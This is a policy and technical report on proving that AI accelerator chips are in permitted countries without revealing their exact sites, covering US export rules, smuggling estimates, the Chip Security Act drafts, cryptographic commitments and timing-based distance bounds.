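# Proving an AI accelerator sits within permitted jurisdictions without revealing its site

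## What is being proved, to whom, and why the site is kept back

AI accelerators are the processors, many of them Nvidia's, that companies install by the thousand to train and run AI models. US rules allow advanced accelerators to be exported to some countries but not others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers those rules, has few ways to tell where a chip ends up once it has gone abroad. Location verification means checking where a chip is running after its sale, using methods that should work even if the owner lies. This report covers a more demanding version, in which the check should establish that a chip is in a permitted country without revealing anything more specific, such as the city or building.

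Suppose a cloud firm in Malaysia rents out computing time on five thousand Nvidia chips. Since 19 November 2026, exports of such chips to Malaysia have needed a US license unless the buyer has a US parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the risk of onward shipment. Suppose BIS then asks the firm to show that its chips are not in China. The firm is willing to do so but would rather not say which building holds them, and BIS does not need to know that for this purpose.

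Officials have a recent reason to want proof of where chips are. On 30 November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia chips into servers, said that some servers reported to be in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. One system held 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, and Gigabyte could not say how it had got there, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte requires its customers to give written assurances against diversion, the trade's word for moving a chip to a place or user its export was not authorized for. The servers were discovered about a year after the shipment, through serial numbers that Bloomberg found in Chinese documents.

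### How many chips go astray

Nobody has a count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The most detailed public estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One newer chip counts as more than one H100. The middle figure would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

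Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up public allegations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of gray-market vendors by the volume each might sell. The medians were fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, though both estimates draw on some of the same cases. The weakest input is the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at about 25%, with a range from 10% to either 60% or 80% (the report gives both upper bounds). Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 at an 80% detection rate and 3 million at 10%.

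Other figures are compatible with this, mostly because the ranges are so wide. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites over 450,000 physical chips for 2024 and 2025 together, close to Epoch AI's own count of 466,000 for the same two years.

In customs data for 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this mismatch as consistent with large-scale smuggling. Individual shipments are harder to find. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, and treats that as an undercount.

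All of these figures cover only chips that physically moved. They exclude a chip that stays in Johor while a Chinese customer rents it over the internet, and that chip would also pass any accurate location test.

### Who takes part, and what each one has

The verifier is whoever relies on the claim. In the Malaysian case that is BIS, and in others it is a chipmaker or an auditor. BIS has license files, trade data, intelligence, industry tips and the results of occasional overseas inspections, but it usually has no continuous source of information. Tavenner's interview with a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes how a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable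 way to know where chips go after the first export.

The operator, here the cloud firm, knows everything BIS wants to know. It also controls the building, the cabling and the network, which matters a lot if it is dishonest. It wants to pass the check because its supply depends on officials' confidence. By late November Nvidia had reportedly halted server shipments to the firm's own country and three neighbors, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). An honest operator and a smuggler both want to pass, so the design cannot assume the operator is either one.

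The remaining two parties are machines. The chip holds a secret key and can sign messages with it. A landmark is a trusted server at a known position that sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the general problem of finding a chip that could be anywhere from the narrower problem of showing that it is not in a restricted country. The Malaysian firm has the narrower problem and makes only a coarse claim, that the chip is inside or outside a region the size of a country. IAPS stresses that these mechanisms let owners make verifiable claims about their chips and do not amount to invasive one-sided monitoring. Whether a given design fits that description depends on what it transmits.

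### The tools in plain words

The chip holds a secret key, a long random number that, in a good design, never leaves its hardware. The verifier can look up the matching public key on a list. The chip can sign any message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce one without the secret key.

A signed message reading "chip 4417 is in Malaysia" would prove very little, because the operator could record it once and resend it for years from anywhere. So the landmark first sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before, and the chip signs that. Because no one could have prepared the reply in advance, a correct signature shows that someone used chip 4417's key after the landmark sent the challenge. It does not show where the key was used, which is why the landmark also needs a clock. It also does not show that the key is still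 inside the chip that Nvidia built.

Attestation is a wider use of the same key, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and state, such as the version of its internal software. IAPS treats location verification as a special kind of attestation. It compares this to a mobile phone, which sends the network its identification number when it registers and is refused if that number is on a list of stolen handsets.

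The other two tools protect the operator. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The operator combines its building's coordinates with a long random number, runs them through a function that nobody can reverse, and gives the random-looking output to BIS. BIS cannot read the coordinates from the output, and the operator cannot later claim to have sealed different ones, because no one can find a second input that gives the same output. Without the random number, BIS could compute the output for every building in Malaysia and look for the match.

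A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and teaches them nothing else. The standard example uses two balls, one red and one green, and a color-blind man who suspects they are the same color. He shows his friend a ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always answer correctly if the colors differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. After twenty right answers he can be confident that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

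In the Malaysian case, the operator would prove that the sealed coordinates lie inside Malaysia's borders. The cryptography does not show that the chips are at those coordinates. An operator whose chips are in Shanghai can seal the coordinates of a warehouse in Johor and correctly prove that those coordinates are in Malaysia. Something physical has to tie the sealed coordinates to the chip, and most of the difficulty in this field is in making that link.

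### Soundness and limited disclosure

A check of this kind must provide soundness and limited disclosure. Soundness means that if the chip is really in China, the verifier has only a small probability of accepting the false claim, whatever the operator tries, and the designer can state that probability beforehand. Limited disclosure means that when the claim is true, BIS should not be able to tell from anything it receives whether the firm has moved its chips between any two buildings in Malaysia.

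(A check that rejected everybody would satisfy both, so honest operators also need to pass most of the time.)

A proof can easily meet one standard and miss the other. A letter from the firm telling BIS that all its chips are in Malaysia discloses nothing beyond that claim, but a smuggler could send the same letter. Gigabyte's written assurances were of this type. A BIS inspector who walks the aisles and reads serial numbers is hard to fool, at least on the day of the visit, but leaves with the address, the floor plan and the number of chips. A voluntary audit discloses the same details. One company under suspicion has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

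Timing can show that a chip is outside a prohibited country, but it can also narrow down the chip's site. Suppose that a chip answers landmarks in Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur and Penang within five milliseconds each. China is too far away for that, so if the key has stayed in the chip, the claim that the chip is outside China is sound. But each exact time also limits the chip to a circle around the landmark, and the area where the three circles overlap may be much smaller than Malaysia. BIS would then learn something closer to the district when it had asked only for the country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, asserts that timing-based checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That can be true of a system that passes on only a yes or a no, but it is much less clear for one that keeps the measured times. And if BIS sees only the yes, it needs some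 reason to believe that whoever worked it out did so honestly, which commitments and zero-knowledge proofs might provide.

### Reasons for keeping the site back

Physical danger has become the most concrete reason to keep a site's location secret. Iran and the United States attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region in the first seven months of 2026, and Iran published a list of 29 technology targets that included sites of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, 2026). The damage can be permanent. Amazon's cloud division said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones in the United Arab Emirates (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The attacks also weaken the case for secrecy, because Iran plainly knew where to aim. Secrecy helps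 most when a site is not yet on a target list, and a central database of every advanced chip's exact position would give attackers such a list if they obtained it.

Commercial secrecy is a common but somewhat weaker reason to withhold a site. Developers negotiate under nondisclosure agreements or through shell companies to get better land prices and subsidies, and to play locations off against one another, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). They also argue that openness tips off competitors, a claim AI Now Institute's *Transparency* reports in order to oppose. Most of these reasons apply before construction. Once a firm's data centers are running, its valuable secrets are how many chips it has and who rents them. The use of nondisclosure agreements is also under pressure, and Microsoft has said it will stop signing them with local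 governments where it builds, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*.

A host state that is setting up its own oversight might well dislike a foreign agency holding a live map of its computing sites. This is an inference from two reports about Malaysia, neither of which mentions such a complaint. In 2025 Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). In November 2026 Malaysia said it was considering its own law to oversee data centers and the use of high-end chips, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. More broadly, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list the verification of chip location among the field's unsolved problems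 and warn that others could use hardware monitoring against people who use their chips legitimately. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in US technology.

An operator can hardly expect to keep its site secret from BIS forever, because BIS already carries out inspections abroad and its inspectors need an address. The case for limited disclosure is stronger when the verifier is a chipmaker or private auditor, or when the check runs automatically many times a day and leaves records that someone could steal.

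### What satellites already show

Keeping the site of a large data center secret may do little, because analysts can recognize its rows of cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation from orbit. Epoch AI maps such sites using satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. Its public list has 96 sites, including two in Malaysia run by DayOne. One of these, Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, has 473 megawatts of computing capacity and ranks fifth in the world by power. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model privately, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so paying customers may see more than the public does.

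The objection is right for a campus of that size, and an operator that claims the campus's existence is a secret deserves little sympathy. But outsiders know much less about what the campus contains. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and that four times out of five the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A hall they put at 100 megawatts could easily draw 70 or 140. In most cases they then infer the type of chip from what the owner is thought to have bought, and use that to work out the number of chips. These methods don't reveal the chips' serial numbers, and who uses the machines is often secret.

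That gap also hurts the verifier, so the map cannot replace a proof. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that Washington blacklisted in November 2026, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's own survey of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. A photograph of the roofs would not have shown that the other 50,000 were missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

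Smaller sites are mostly not on the map. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with an interval from 30% to 79%, and says that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing from it. The Malaysian firm's five thousand chips, at roughly two kilowatts each with cooling, would draw about ten megawatts. They might fill a few rooms in a building shared with other tenants, and the building would look ordinary from above.

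## What US export rules and the Chip Security Act ask for

BIS controls who may receive advanced AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which list the chips under entry 3A090 and the computers built around them under 4A090. Shipping either one can require a license, depending on the destination, recipient or use. Moving a chip after the first sale can require a separate license, whether the holder sends it from Malaysia to Thailand (a reexport) or hands it to a new user inside Malaysia (an in-country transfer).

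BIS first restricted these chips in October 2022, and BIS (2023) tightened the controls a year later to slow China's military modernization. The current version dates from 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect as an interim final rule, meaning that it applies while the public can still comment on it. (The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" throughout, because an executive order told agencies to do so.)

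### Destination, headquarters and remote use

A location check can help most with the destination rules. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to countries in BIS Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting other officials. The exemption for buyers with a US headquarters or parent covers all five if the exporter files certain reports. The same rule formally repealed the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license requirement that BIS never enforced.

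A chip that requires an export license can be in China legally if the license is granted. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications for certain chips. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Washington now allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case. A verifier that learns only that a chip is in China therefore still has to look up the license.

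BIS also looks at who owns the buyer. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country needs a license for advanced chips even if it plans to install them elsewhere. The November rule extends this to renting. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to such a company. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

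The renting rule also applies to data centers. If one begins supplying a Chinese company on that scale after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator may be the one who needs the license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the physical controls through remote computing in third countries.

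If the Malaysian cloud firm sold a thousand chips to a nearby company whose parent is in Beijing, the sale could break the rules, but the chips would still pass a location check, just as rented ones would. BIS relies on paperwork for these cases, and even with a proof of location, data centers and exporters would still have to investigate their customers, including their indirect ownership.

### Four versions of the Chip Security Act

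The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department, which contains BIS, require a way to check on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the nearly identical U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later. In August, Huizenga redrafted it as an addition to the annual defense bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised bill's main clauses. Huizenga revised the text again on 28 June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

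| Version | What the check must establish | Permitted mechanisms | Deadline after enactment | Privacy and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bills | "Location verification", with no definition | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | 180 days | Commerce must "prioritize confidentiality" in later add-ons only; it may record each chip's location and user |
| August 2025 amendment | Location verification, still undefined | Audits, company certifications, timed replies to a landmark, or others Commerce accepts | One year | Commerce must reduce confidentiality and cybersecurity risks in later add-ons only; same power to keep records |
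| March 2026 committee text | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Audits, timed replies or other listed options | One year | Same power to keep records |
| June 2026 amendment | Same as March, but only as far as Commerce's own recommendations go | Same list as August, with more firms able to vouch for their chips | One year, after a report at 210 days and draft rules at 270 | Same as August, plus guidance for countries with their own data laws |

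The biggest change in the 2026 texts is that the check only has to establish whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines that as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. The 2025 texts never define location verification, but they require license holders to tell BIS if they get credible information that a chip is somewhere other than "the location specified in the application". If the application gives a street address, a chip that moves from Johor to Penang is in the wrong place, and a claim that it is in Malaysia isn't enough.

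This narrower test suits an operator that wants to keep its site private, because a coarse claim about location could satisfy it. But it also misses more violations. For example, moving chips from Malaysia to Indonesia without a license would break the November rule, but the check would not flag the move unless the Secretary had named Indonesia. And because of the word "illegally", an H200 that reached China under a license does not count as diverted.

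### What would count as a check

The list of mechanisms first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft that shows the changes to the May text. A company could submit to periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination. A US-headquartered company could instead certify that it still has all its chips, if Commerce is satisfied that the company keeps secure control of them. A third option is for the chip to answer a trusted landmark server, which the bill calls "ping-based location verification". Commerce could also accept any other method that gives it enough confidence.

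These are alternatives. By Rehman's reading, any one of them is enough, and Commerce chooses which, so the act could become law without any chip ever being timed from a landmark. The June amendment goes further by letting Commerce accept statements from any company it considers reliable, which could include the Malaysian firm, and set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce might therefore demand timing in Malaysia and accept a signed letter from an American cloud company in Ireland. That would be a sensible use of effort if diversion is concentrated in a few countries, but a signed assurance failed in Gigabyte's case.

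The July redraft also dropped the May bills' instructions that Commerce study "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, and ways to alter illegally acquired chips. It added that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a set area. The act also does not direct Commerce to require location hardware on the chip, which the June amendment describes as a mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware".

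These clauses limit what Commerce must do, but they don't forbid it from doing more under other powers. In practice, they point toward checks that run on existing chip hardware, so the soundness of a timing check would depend on how well existing chips protect their keys.

The requirement may not cover chips that are already abroad. It applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so the Malaysian firm's existing machines would seem to fall outside it until they changed hands or crossed a border.

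### Deadlines and loopholes

The May bills gave Commerce 180 days, and every later version gives it a year. If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report in late July 2027, draft rules in late September and a final requirement by the end of the year. Rehman, who is alarmed by how fast AI is advancing and has no legal training, considers this far too slow. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. Rehman suspects that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines, but presents this as an assumption.

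The June wording weakens the act in ways less visible than the changes to its timetable. The committee's March text required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself sends to Congress, so an unenthusiastic department could limit its own obligations by recommending little.

The June text also weakened the reporting duty. Under the March text, the final rule had to make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after reasonable time for repairs. Under the June text, the rule "may include" such a duty. This matters for enforcement because a smuggled chip is likely to stop responding, and without the duty a chipmaker could notice this and not report it.

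Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that its existing powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

### Where the bill stands

The committee vote in March was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release issued the same day by the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga. Some accounts describe a voice vote, but the press release is better evidence because it gives an exact tally, which a voice vote doesn't produce. The bill looked cheap, at least for the government. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a Congressional Budget Office estimate, put the spending that Congress would need to approve at $12 million through 2031. That would pay for studies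 and rule-writing, but probably not for a large government network of landmarks.

Supporters then looked for a bill certain to pass. By July they were trying to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Cotton's stand-alone bill had gone to the Senate Banking Committee, so its chair, Tim Scott, had a say in whether the defense bill could include the chip measures.

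Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one needed and, citing Bloomberg, expected the combined House and Senate text within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good. But as of 5 December 2026 the act was not yet law, and the negotiators could still choose the stricter or looser version, or write another.

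### The dispute over feasibility and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the House bill, says Nvidia privately told him that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarized in November 2026.

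Foster's account is one side of a private conversation, from a politician who wants the bill to pass. It also need not contradict the trade group, because a company can think it feasible to time the replies of chips it already sells and still doubt that anyone can build a check that a determined smuggler cannot beat. Nvidia's conduct is stronger evidence than either statement. The company now requires some foreign cloud firms to run its location-checking software, which makes it hard to maintain that no check is feasible but doesn't settle whether the check is sound.

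Security critics also object that a feature built to monitor or control a chip gives attackers something new to exploit. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would be a gift to hackers. The bill's supporters can reply that the current text doesn't require anyone to install a kill switch, and that signing a random number doesn't give anyone control over a chip. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, warns against inaction on the grounds that China has repeatedly obtained restricted chips by smuggling and used them to power its AI models.

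Supporters have the stronger argument about kill switches. The critics' broader concern about vulnerabilities is reasonable, and the drafters partly accept it, since every version of the bill directs Commerce to study whether the mechanisms would introduce new ones. For a timing check, the weak spot may be the server that stores the measured times rather than the chip.

### How much location data Commerce could collect

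All the versions let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, but none defines how precise "location" must be, so either a country or a room number would do. The August 2025 draft contains a bracketed question from one of its drafters: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June amendment keeps the power and widens the group who would have to supply the information to include anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security.

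The privacy clauses do little to limit this. The instruction to reduce confidentiality risks covers only the enhanced mechanisms that might come years later, not the first round of checks or the record. The June text adds that Commerce must consult privacy experts, ask for comments on how companies should share information securely, and explain how its rules would work in countries with data-privacy or data-localization laws. Malaysia could use that last provision to argue for a check that discloses less, if its laws gave it grounds.

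Rehman wants the record to be mandatory because a complete list of chips and their locations could one day help verify an international treaty on AI. But such a treaty might need only the number of chips in each country.

Commerce could therefore satisfy the 2026 texts by asking each operator for a coarse location claim. That would arguably satisfy the 2025 texts too, since they leave location verification undefined. But no version would prevent Commerce from asking for every address. For a licensed export, it may already have one address from the application. A stricter rule would add a running record of where the chips go afterward. Under the June text, the Malaysian firm's best opportunity to argue against such a record would come in 2027, when Commerce would have to publish its draft rules and take public comments.

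## Wording the claim: approved country, excluded country or distance from a point

The 2026 versions of the Chip Security Act focus on whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden, whereas an export license names a place where the chip is supposed to be. A location check can test for either, and the choice determines how accurate the check must be and how much it reveals about the site.

Let c be the chip's position at the moment it replies to a landmark, and let d(a, b) be the distance between two points along the Earth's surface. The operator can then make any of three claims:

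- The chip is inside a permitted region P, such as Malaysia: c ∈ P.
- The chip is outside an excluded region X, such as China: c ∉ X.
- The chip is within r kilometers of a landmark L: d(c, L) ≤ r.

A timing check directly supports only the distance claim, which places the chip in a disc B of radius r kilometers around L. If B lies wholly inside the permitted region P (B ⊆ P), the check also proves that the chip is in P. If B doesn't touch the excluded region X (B ∩ X = ∅), the check proves that the chip is outside X. IAPS uses this second condition to decide where landmarks will work, requiring the nearest restricted point to be farther away than the distance bound.

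Suppose the Malaysian firm's chip replies to a landmark in Johor Bahru fast enough to place it within 300 km. That disc contains Singapore and part of Sumatra, so it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. But the disc is far from China, so the excluded-country claim holds.

If the approved and excluded areas don't overlap, any evidence that a chip is inside the approved area also shows that it is outside the excluded one. The excluded-country claim is therefore never harder to prove than the approved-country claim, and it never gives the verifier more information. The 300 km disc gives the verifier more information than either claim, so an operator that wants to keep its site private should share only the conclusion that the chip is inside the approved area or outside the excluded one.

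### How much error a border allows

Even a perfect measurement cannot give a radius smaller than the true distance from landmark to chip, d(L, c). The excluded-country claim fails once the radius reaches the nearest excluded point, at distance d(L, X). The room for error is the difference:

d(L, X) − d(L, c)

The direct route from the landmark to the excluded region is never longer than the route through the chip, so d(L, X) ≤ d(L, c) + d(c, X). The room for error therefore can't exceed d(c, X), the chip's distance from the excluded region, wherever the landmark is. Adding landmarks doesn't raise this limit, because the measurement from at least one of them must still rule out the excluded point nearest the chip. The same limit applies to the permitted-region claim, with the chip's distance to the edge of P in place of d(c, X).

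The table applies this limit to several cities, using approximate straight-line distances over the Earth's surface.

| Chip in | Claim | Nearest place to rule out | Most error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Outside China | Hainan island | 1,950 km |
| Tokyo | Outside China | Jilin province, near the Sea of Japan | 1,080 km |
| Seoul | Outside China | Tip of the Shandong peninsula | 380 km |
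| Hanoi | Outside China | Land border near Lang Son | 140 km |
| Seoul | Outside North Korea | Land border | 40 km |
| Singapore | In Singapore | Malaysia or Indonesia | Under 20 km |

A chip in Singapore can prove that it is outside China even if the measurement is off by a thousand kilometers. Proving that it is in Singapore is nearly impossible, because Malaysia is about a kilometer away across the Johor Strait and light in optical fiber covers 20 km in a tenth of a millisecond.

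Hanoi falls between these cases. An unsigned memo that builds on the IAPS study and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research with a median error below 100 km. That is less than 140 km, but half the errors were larger than the median. The memo recommends especially dense landmarks near the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas.

Distances between well-known cities can overstate how far a city is from an excluded country. IAPS gives the distance from Seoul to Qingdao, about 600 km, as an example of a border problem, but the nearest Chinese soil is about 220 km closer to Seoul than that. Singapore has a comfortable margin, but it shrinks to about 1,300 km if the verifier counts the bases China has built on reefs in the Spratly Islands as part of China.

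Widening P can make a permitted-region claim provable. "In Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia" is much easier to prove than "in Singapore", and exports to all three have needed the same kind of US license since November. A wider P won't help a verifier whose license names only Singapore, because moving the chip to Johor, in Malaysia, would count as a reexport.

### Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai

IAPS tested the excluded-country claim with real network measurements. In its example, a Japanese company installs a restricted chip in central Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds on average to travel one way between data centers in the two cities. At 200 km per millisecond, roughly the speed of light in fiber, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China.

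That conclusion holds, but narrowly. The part of China nearest to Osaka, a strip of Jilin province bordering Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km away, roughly 25 km outside the disc. The disc does cover South Korea and part of North Korea, so the same reply cannot prove that the chip is in Japan, or that it is outside every country under a US arms embargo. IAPS sets North Korea aside because the country is so cut off from the internet that a reply from there in under five milliseconds is extremely unlikely. This is reasonable, but it relies on a judgment about networks as well as the geometry.

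The assumed signal speed matters just as much. Signals can travel faster than they do in fiber, for instance by radio, so IAPS suggests assuming the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, if the verifier fears that someone will exploit this. The Tokyo chip's disc would then have a radius of 1,400 km and would include Shanghai.

In the second half of the example, the company resells the chip to a buyer who runs it in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the radius to 4,848 km. That disc covers Tokyo and Bangkok as well as Shanghai, so the chip could be inside or outside China. The operator has failed to prove it is outside, which IAPS treats as grounds for investigation.

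*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a harsher default, in which the regulator could assume that a chip is in a restricted place if the measurements can't rule it out. Without some such rule, an operator could evade the check by slowing its replies. But honest operators with poor connections or sites near a border would also fail.

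### Where the legal edges lie

Hong Kong and Shenzhen share a border, so timing couldn't show which side a chip is on. A US claim doesn't need that distinction, because BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing since a rule published in the Federal Register (2020), although Hong Kong still runs its own customs system. BIS's November 2026 rule lists Macau separately from Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, so a claim that a chip is "outside every D:5 country" doesn't rule out Macau. A verifier that cares about Macau has to add it by name to the list of excluded places.

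Overseas territories can leave P in scattered pieces. Under BIS's *Part 738*, a territory that doesn't appear on the agency's country chart gets the same licensing treatment as its parent country. The Cayman Islands, more than 7,000 km from London, therefore count with the United Kingdom. Any disc around a London landmark that covered both would also cover a large area outside them, so a claim about the United Kingdom under this licensing rule needs landmarks near each piece.

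An excluded region can also lie inside a permitted country. BIS's *Temporarily occupied Crimea region of Ukraine and covered regions of Ukraine* requires a license for nearly everything sent to Crimea and sets separate prohibitions for the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. Yet BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* applies Ukraine's country-group designations to Crimea. A chip in Sevastopol could therefore truthfully pass a check for "in Ukraine" unless the verifier excluded those regions from P.

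The same supplement extends Crimea to any waters claimed on the basis of its annexation, so X can include areas of sea. A ship on the high seas would satisfy "outside China" but fail "in Malaysia" or a claim naming any other country. The license determines which result the verifier wants, and the wording should settle this in advance. Free zones are a smaller problem. Customs officers treat goods in them differently, but the zones are on the host country's land, so an ordinary map puts them inside P. Customs and export-control boundaries can differ, as they do for Hong Kong, and a verifier that wants to exclude a free zone has to draw its outline.

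### When a country's status changes

The list of excluded countries can change after a proof is made. The State Department removed Cambodia from its arms-embargo list on 7 November 2025, but BIS (2026) made the matching change to group D:5 only on 3 February 2026. In between, the two published lists differed, and the law firm Thompson Hine reported that exporters were confused about which to follow. The State Department's list took legal precedence. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* explains that a change to that list alters D:5 at once, even before BIS updates its own text. For almost three months, a correct proof that a chip in Phnom Penh was outside D:5 could still fail a check that used BIS's published list.

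Malaysia's status changed in the other direction and much faster. BIS filed its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A proof from 18 November that a chip was in Malaysia would still be true, but a proof that it was "in a country that needs no license" would have been out of date the next day. Morrison Foerster also notes a conditional 30-day exception for shipments already on their way, so the law didn't treat every chip alike even then.

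It is safer to prove a geographical fact and let the verifier apply the law to it. The operator can do this without naming the country, by claiming to be in one of the countries on a fixed, dated list. The verifier can check later whether the legal status of any country on the list has changed. A complete claim might read: "At 09:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, someone used chip 4417's key outside mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau."

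### How long a claim stays good

The claim should state the time of the check because the check only shows where the chip was at that moment, and the operator can move it as soon as the check is over. A cargo plane flies from Singapore to Hainan in under three hours, and a truck can reach the Chinese border from Hanoi in an afternoon.

In practice it lasts somewhat longer, because a stolen chip is of little use until it is running again. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne and needs a lot of power and liquid cooling at its destination, so moving and restarting one would probably take days at least. A single chip on a card is much easier to carry. A sensible expiry date therefore depends on the hardware as well as the distance to the border.

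The interval between checks limits how long a diverted chip can run before a reply fails or goes missing. The Gigabyte servers were reported in Shanghai about a year after shipment. Weekly checks could have produced a failed or missing reply within a week of the move. But two successful replies a month apart don't show where the chip was in between, and more frequent checks produce more measurements that someone might use to work out the site.

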